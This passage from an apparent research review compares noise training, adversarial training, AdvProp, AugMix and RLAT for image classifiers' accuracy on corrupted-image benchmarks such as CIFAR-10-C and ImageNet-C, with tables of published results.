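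These averages cover all 15 corruptions, and Benz and colleagues do not report fog or contrast separately for the adversarially trained networks. For a small standard network on CIFAR-10-C, the correction made almost no difference to accuracy at medium contrast (80.6% before and after), although training on that corruption reached 91.6%. Rescaling alone did not help there, but the hypothesis is not about standard networks.

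Fading probably doesn't fully explain why accuracy falls on fog. When Şirin and colleagues removed the lowest frequencies from foggy pictures, accuracy rose sharply even though the remaining detail was still faded, so the cloud pattern must have caused much of the accuracy loss in those tasks. One could separate the two effects by testing networks trained at each radius on pictures with only the cloud pattern added and on pictures that are only faded.

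## Evaluations of other models, and why published results disagree

Studies of noise training and adversarial training report effects on corrupted images ranging from a ten-point gain to a thirteen-point loss in accuracy. In 2019, Ford and colleagues found that both methods helped on CIFAR-10-C. In 2020, Rusak and colleagues found that noise helped on ImageNet-C, but that adversarially trained networks scored about ten points lower than standard ones. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, measured an even larger loss, whereas Kireev and colleagues found a slight gain on ImageNet-100. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over corruptions.

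| Source | Network and test set | Training | Standard network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10-C | Noise, random σ up to 0.1 | 76.3 | 81.2 |
| Ford and colleagues | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10-C | Adversarial, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 76.3 | 80.9 |
| Ford and colleagues | Inception v3, ImageNet-C in memory | Noise, random σ up to 0.4 | 45.0 | 52.6 |
| Rusak and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | Noise, σ = 0.5, half of each batch | 39.2 | 49.4 |
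| Rusak and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | Adversarial, existing network | 39.2 | 29.1 |
| Rusak and colleagues | ResNet-152, ImageNet-C | Adversarial, existing network | 45.0 | 35.0 |
| Kireev and colleagues | ResNet-18, ImageNet-100-C | Adversarial, ℓ2 radius 0.05 | 47.5 | 48.4 |
| Amerehi and Healy | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | Adversarial, ℓ∞ radius 0.03 | 41.9 | 28.6 |

The averages do not all cover the same corruptions. Ford and colleagues leave out Gaussian noise throughout. Their CIFAR-10-C average also omits frost and adds speckle noise and Gaussian blur, and their in-memory ImageNet-C average omits motion blur, snow and frost. Comparing two networks within a row is therefore safer than comparing networks across rows.

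### The 2019 comparison on CIFAR-10-C

In the comparison by Ford and colleagues, Gaussian augmentation beat adversarial training by only 0.3 points, and that lead came from the noise corruptions. Without shot, impulse and speckle noise, the averages calculated from their figures are 81.8% for adversarial training, 80.7% for standard training and 79.4% for Gaussian augmentation. Adversarial training beat Gaussian augmentation on all five blurs, averaging 81.8% against 76.5%. Standard training averaged 74.6% on the blurs but was the best of the three on defocus blur and motion blur.

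Both methods did badly on severe fog and low contrast. At the mildest contrast setting, accuracy was 94.7% for the standard network, 90.5% for the noise-trained one and 86.7% for the adversarially trained one. At the harshest setting, the figures were 85.7%, 19.4% and 55.3%, which left the noise-trained network not far above the 10% expected from guessing. On the harshest fog, the standard network scored 76.6%, the noise-trained one 38.0% and the adversarially trained one 44.2%.

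The ranking also depends on how strongly each method is applied. When Ford and colleagues raised the upper limit on σ from 0.1 to 0.4, the average accuracy for Gaussian augmentation fell from 81.2% to 74.7%, below standard training. Mądry and colleagues had built the adversarially trained network to resist attacks. Neither method had its strength tuned for corruptions, so the 0.3-point gap between them is weak evidence about which is better.

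### ImageNet-C: noise helps, and networks built to resist attacks do worse

Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, adding noise to half of each batch. The best noise level they tried was σ = 0.5. Accuracy on corruptions outside the noise group rose by 4.8 points on average, with gains of about 7 points on blur, 6 on digital corruptions and 1.5 on weather. Accuracy did not change on contrast and fell by about 2 points on fog.

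They also trained a network on speckle noise, which is not among the 15 test corruptions. It reached 46.4% over all 15, compared with 39.2% for the standard network. Much of the benefit therefore does not require training on a test corruption, although speckle is similar enough to the test noises to help with them.

The adversarially trained models tested were existing ImageNet networks, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152 with an added denoising layer. These are the accuracies in per cent.

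| Corruption | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarial | ResNet-152, standard | ResNet-152, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| Shot noise | 27.0 | 19.1 | 34.3 | 34.4 |
| Impulse noise | 23.8 | 12.4 | 29.6 | 24.8 |
| Defocus blur | 38.7 | 21.4 | 45.1 | 22.1 |
| Glass blur | 26.8 | 30.8 | 32.8 | 31.7 |
| Motion blur | 38.7 | 30.4 | 48.4 | 30.9 |
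| Zoom blur | 36.2 | 31.4 | 40.5 | 32.0 |
| Snow | 32.5 | 24.4 | 38.7 | 42.0 |
| Frost | 38.1 | 25.6 | 43.9 | 40.4 |
| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 | 49.1 | 4.6 |
| Brightness | 68.0 | 51.1 | 71.2 | 58.8 |
| Contrast | 39.1 | 7.8 | 42.8 | 9.3 |
| Elastic transform | 45.2 | 45.4 | 51.1 | 47.2 |
| Pixelation | 44.8 | 53.4 | 50.5 | 54.1 |
| JPEG | 53.4 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 58.0 |

Fog and contrast account for about half of each network's total loss. Part of the rest reflects a general decline, as the adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 60.5% of clean images correctly, against 75.2% for the standard one in the same test. It still gained 8.6 points on pixelation and 4.0 on glass blur, two of the corruptions on which adversarial training at a small radius helped most on CIFAR-10.

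Rusak and colleagues also tested an AlexNet trained against universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many pictures at once. Its average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 21.1% to 22.2%, but fell from 23.9% to 23.1% when noise corruptions were excluded. They concluded that robustness to attacks does not imply robustness to corruptions. Robustness transferred more in the other direction, with noise training raising the ResNet-50's accuracy under small ℓ2 attacks from 41.1% to 49.0%, about halfway to the adversarially trained network's 58.1%.

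### AdvProp

One form of adversarial training had already improved accuracy on ImageNet-C by then. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, argued that attacked and clean pictures have different statistics, so a network that normalises them together estimates both badly. Their method, AdvProp, gives the network two sets of batch-normalisation layers and shares all other weights. Each training step does the following:

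1. It attacks a clean batch, using the auxiliary normalisation layers.
2. It computes the loss on the clean batch through the main layers and on the attacked batch through the auxiliary ones.
3. It updates the weights to reduce the sum of the two losses.

AdvProp removes the auxiliary layers at test time, so every image passes through layers that normalised only clean images during training. The attacks had ℓ∞ radii between 1/255 and 4/255. All the networks, with or without AdvProp, were also trained with AutoAugment.

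AdvProp lowered mCE for every size of EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks. mCE fell from 70.7 to 66.2 for B0, the smallest, and from 62.3 to 56.2 for B5. B7, the largest in the standard family, reached 52.9, an improvement of 6.5 points according to the abstract but 9.0 according to the introduction. Clean accuracy also rose, by 0.7 points for B7. When Xie and colleagues trained B3 only on attacked pictures, its clean accuracy fell from 81.7% to 78.2%.

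The gain also appears in models other than EfficientNets. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that AdvProp improved a ResNet-50 by 6.5 points on ImageNet-C and 0.8 points on clean images.

These gains look large compared with the 0.9 points that Kireev and colleagues obtained from plain adversarial training on ImageNet-100. They found almost no difference on corruptions between AdvProp and plain ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10, and concluded that separate normalisation is unnecessary. That may not hold on ImageNet, where they do not report a test of AdvProp. The two studies also used different attacks, networks and numbers of classes, so separate normalisation may not explain the larger gain. Network size alone is unlikely to explain it, because even B0 improved by 4.5 points of mCE.

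### The radius

The radius is the most clearly tested of the proposed explanations. Kireev and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-10 with a single architecture, and adversarial training improved corruption robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 but not at 8/255. They switched from one-step to ten-step attacks at the larger radius, but ℓ2 training, which used one step throughout, also lost its gain as the radius grew. The radius therefore accounts for much of the disagreement about adversarial training.

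It does not explain why the 8/255 network of Ford and colleagues still gained 4.6 points. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to the training settings and the network, because they used an 18-layer ResNet and Ford and colleagues used a much wider one. When they repeated the search for the best radius on a wide ResNet, they got 84.8% with ℓ∞ training and 85.5% with ℓ2 training, against 75.6% without either. A wide network may therefore keep some of the benefit at 8/255, but tuning the radius roughly doubles the gain.

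The evidence for ImageNet is less direct. Amerehi and Healy used a radius of 0.03, nearly 8/255, and their network lost 13.3 points on corrupted images and 11.3 on clean ones. The small-radius networks of Kireev and colleagues lost nothing on average, but they had fewer layers and only a hundred classes to distinguish. Kireev and colleagues published ImageNet-100 results only for each method's best radius, so their figures do not show how quickly accuracy falls as the radius grows. A smaller radius probably removes the harm on ImageNet, but a gain as large as on CIFAR-10 is doubtful.

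The favourable results do not come from tuning on the test corruptions. When Kireev and colleagues chose the radius again using only the benchmark's four extra corruptions, the best ℓ2 radius did not change on either dataset. The best ℓ∞ radius changed on ImageNet-100, but accuracy on the 15 test corruptions stayed the same.

### Compressed files

Ford and colleagues tested the effect of compression on the same two Inception networks. Compression removed most of the benefit of noise training on the noise group, where the gain fell from about 28 points with corruptions applied in memory to 4 on the published JPEG files. It changed the benefit little on the nine other corruptions they measured both ways, where the average gain was 3.0 points in memory and 3.9 on the files.

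It also hid the losses on fog and contrast. Noise training lowered accuracy on each by about 6 points in memory but by only 0.1 on the files. For example, at the fourth contrast severity, accuracy fell from 30.7% to 17.3% in memory and from 16.2% to 13.1% on the files. At the mildest severity, noise training lowered accuracy by 1.7 points in memory but raised it by 1.4 on the files.

Noise training can therefore appear harmless on fog when a network is tested on the files, but show a clear loss when the same network is tested on images corrupted in memory. CIFAR-10-C avoids this problem because its images are stored as uncompressed arrays.

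### Noise scheme and fine-tuning

Rusak and colleagues called the effect Ford and colleagues had found on ImageNet-C weak, and repeated the experiment with their own procedure. Both groups used Inception v3 and a maximum noise σ of 0.4, and the results below are all from the JPEG files. Ford and colleagues trained from scratch with random σ, while Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned on batches in which half the images were clean. The table shows the gain in accuracy over each group's own standard network, calculated from the group's accuracy on each corruption.

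| Group | Gain from scratch, random σ | Gain from fine-tuning, half clean |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 3.7 | 19.7 |
| Blur | 3.8 | 9.1 |
| Weather | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Digital | 4.7 | 3.6 |

Fine-tuning with half-clean batches did much better on noise and blur and slightly worse on weather and digital corruptions. Outside the noise group, the average gains were close, at 4.9 and 4.0 points. The effect Ford and colleagues found was therefore weak mainly on noise, which is also where compression had reduced their network's accuracy most. Rusak and colleagues' procedure somehow avoided that loss, since their network scored 60.8% on compressed Gaussian noise, compared with 40.3% for Ford and colleagues' network.

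This comparison changes both the noise scheme and the starting point, so it cannot separate their effects. Kireev and colleagues compared fully noisy and half-clean batches directly, and training with half-clean batches gave far better results on both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-100-C. On CIFAR-10-C, the largest improvement outside the noise group was on blur, which matches the table. The clean half, rather than fine-tuning, probably produced most of the extra gain on blur.

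Rusak and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 trained with noise from scratch for 120 epochs did worse than a fine-tuned one, but they give no figures. Fine-tuning is not essential, because Kireev and colleagues trained their half-clean network from scratch and it gained 7.7 points on ImageNet-100-C. Fine-tuning also does not make adversarial training at a large radius effective, since Amerehi and Healy fine-tuned too and still got poor results.

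### Image size

When half of each batch is clean, the best noise level is σ = 0.5 on ImageNet-100 and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. Image size may explain the difference. Shrinking a 224-pixel image to 32 pixels averages each 7 × 7 block, which divides the standard deviation of independent pixel noise by seven. Noise of σ = 0.5 then becomes noise of about 0.07, close to the CIFAR-10 optimum. A network that recognises objects by their larger shapes would average over neighbouring pixels in a similar way. This calculation ignores the clipping of noisy pixels to the range from 0 to 1, which matters at σ = 0.5.

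Image size might also explain why adversarial training gains so little on ImageNet-100, but none of these studies tested its effect separately. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 also differ in their classes and number of training images. A direct test would be to train the same network on the same images at two resolutions and search for the best radius at each.

### Results from 2025, and the gaps in them

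The newer evidence on adversarial training mostly confirms the old. Amerehi and Healy fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for ten epochs with ten-step attacks. They plot error rates for each corruption and severity, and the standard network does better in most cases. (They call their summary score mCE, but it is the plain average error, without division by AlexNet's.)

They also gave each attacked picture a label that combined its class with a marker for the attack, so the network learned to recognise the perturbation as well as the object. Accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.6% on ImageNet-C, and from 29.7% to 67.3% under 40-step PGD. The network still scored 8.4 points lower on ImageNet-C than the standard one. Part of the harm at a large radius therefore depends on how the network uses the attacked pictures, but no change of labels at this radius made adversarial training beneficial in their experiments.

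In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 existing vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured how often each model misclassified distorted versions of images it had classified correctly in their original form, and averaged this failure rate over six kinds of distortion, including ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R.

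Ten times as much training data was associated with a failure rate 3.2 points lower, but models trained on more data also tend to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, ten times the data was associated with a drop of only 0.5 points, and ten times the parameters with a drop of 12.5. The largest DINOv2 model, trained without labels on 142 million selected images, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as much data came close. ResNet-50 had a failure rate near 50%.

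These differences are much larger than the gains from noise or adversarial training, so the choice of model may matter more than adding either method. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the models also differ in architecture, data selection and training objective. The fitted figures also average over distortions such as geometric masks and pasted objects, so they are not specific to ImageNet-C. None of the 36 models had trained on worst-case ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations, so the study does not test whether such training would still help a large model.

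The gains on blur from training with noise were measured on convolutional networks, and they vary even among these. In experiments by Rusak and colleagues, adversarial noise training produced an average gain outside the noise group of 5.4 points for a ResNet-50 and 2.8 for a DenseNet-121. It remains open whether a transformer fine-tuned on noise would improve on blur.

The ImageNet-C comparisons do not cover gradient regularisation. Ford et al., Rusak et al., and Amerehi and Healy did not include it, and Kireev et al. report it only for CIFAR-10-C. The finding that a gradient penalty recovers less than half of the benefit of adversarial training therefore comes from experiments on small images with one architecture.

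### AugMix, DeepAugment and RLAT

Methods that vary the training pictures more broadly often do better than noise or adversarial training. AugMix applies several chains of simple operations, such as rotation and posterisation, to a picture and blends the results. An optional consistency term penalises differences between the network's predictions for the original and augmented versions. DeepAugment distorts training pictures by passing them through an image-processing network.

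Relaxed perceptual adversarial training (RLAT) is the method that Kireev and colleagues developed from their results. It starts from LPIPS, a distance that compares two pictures by the responses they cause inside a neural network. LPIPS follows the severity of most corruptions better than ℓ2 distance does, though not the severity of noise. Finding the worst picture within a given LPIPS distance is slow, because checking the distance requires another pass through the network. RLAT avoids this by perturbing the layers directly. If g₁ to g_L are the parts of the network in order, it solves

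$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_L}\ \ell\big(g_L(\dots g_1(x+\delta_1)\dots+\delta_L),\,y\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\lVert\delta_l\rVert_2\le\varepsilon_l .$$

RLAT relaxes the problem by allowing perturbations to the network's layers that no actual image could produce. Each layer's perturbation has its own limit, so one gradient step can set them all at once. On CIFAR-10, RLAT took 1.8 hours to train, compared with 1.3 hours for ordinary one-step adversarial training and 9.4 hours for an earlier perceptual method.

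The table shows how much RLAT adds to other methods' average accuracy on corruptions. Stylised training includes pictures repainted in the style of artworks. The adversarial noise here can form patterns across neighbouring pixels.

| Other training | CIFAR-10-C, without RLAT | CIFAR-10-C, with RLAT | ImageNet-100-C, without RLAT | ImageNet-100-C, with RLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 84.1 | 47.5 | 48.8 |
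| DeepAugment | 85.3 | 87.8 | – | – |
| AugMix | 86.6 | 88.5 | 52.3 | 54.8 |
| AugMix with consistency term | 88.6 | 89.6 | 59.3 | 61.1 |
| Stylised pictures | – | – | 53.7 | 54.3 |
| Adversarial noise | – | – | 57.7 | 58.3 |

On CIFAR-10-C, RLAT adds 9.5 points to standard training but only 1.0 to AugMix with the consistency term, so most of its gain alone overlaps with the gain from the augmentations. Ordinary ℓ2 adversarial training combines with AugMix almost as well, reaching 88.3% without the consistency term and 89.0% with it. On ImageNet-100-C, by contrast, RLAT adds more to AugMix than to standard training.

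AugMix alone beats ordinary ℓ2 adversarial training by 3.2 points on CIFAR-10-C and 3.9 on ImageNet-100-C, and it beats RLAT by 2.5 and 3.5 points respectively. Gaussian augmentation that leaves half the images clean does better than AugMix on ImageNet-100-C, with 55.2% accuracy, but that average includes the noise group. On the 1,000-class ImageNet-C with the noise group excluded, Rusak and colleagues measured 50.4% accuracy for an AugMix ResNet-50 and 47.1% for their noise-trained ResNet-50.

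The two kinds of training also help with different corruptions. AugMix raised accuracy on motion blur from 39% to 54% and on contrast from 39% to 51%. Noise training reached 43% on motion blur and did not improve accuracy on contrast, but it was slightly ahead of AugMix on glass blur and JPEG compression. Rusak and colleagues point out that some AugMix operations resemble the test corruptions, particularly posterisation, which resembles JPEG compression, but this can't explain the gains on motion blur.

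### Shifts that are not synthetic corruptions

Large gains on ImageNet-C do not reliably carry over to other unusual images. In the ImageNet-100 experiments of Kireev and colleagues, neither adversarial training nor noise helped on the natural photographs of ImageNet-A or the renditions of ImageNet-R, and RLAT changed the two scores by only 0.4 and −0.1 points, respectively. AugMix improved accuracy on corruptions but lowered it on ImageNet-R from 33.2% to 31.5%. Stylised training raised ImageNet-R accuracy to 35.1%, and to 37.0% with RLAT, perhaps because the repainted training images resemble the test set.

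AdvProp did better on both datasets. According to *Fast AdvProp*, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R by 6.0 points. On ImageNet-A, Xie and colleagues found gains of 0.4 points for EfficientNet-B0, 5.0 for B5 and 7.0 for B7. B0's small gain is consistent with the results of Kireev and colleagues for a ResNet-18. Adversarial training may therefore help with difficult natural photographs only when the network is large, but the ResNet-50's gain on ImageNet-R suggests that size matters less for renditions.
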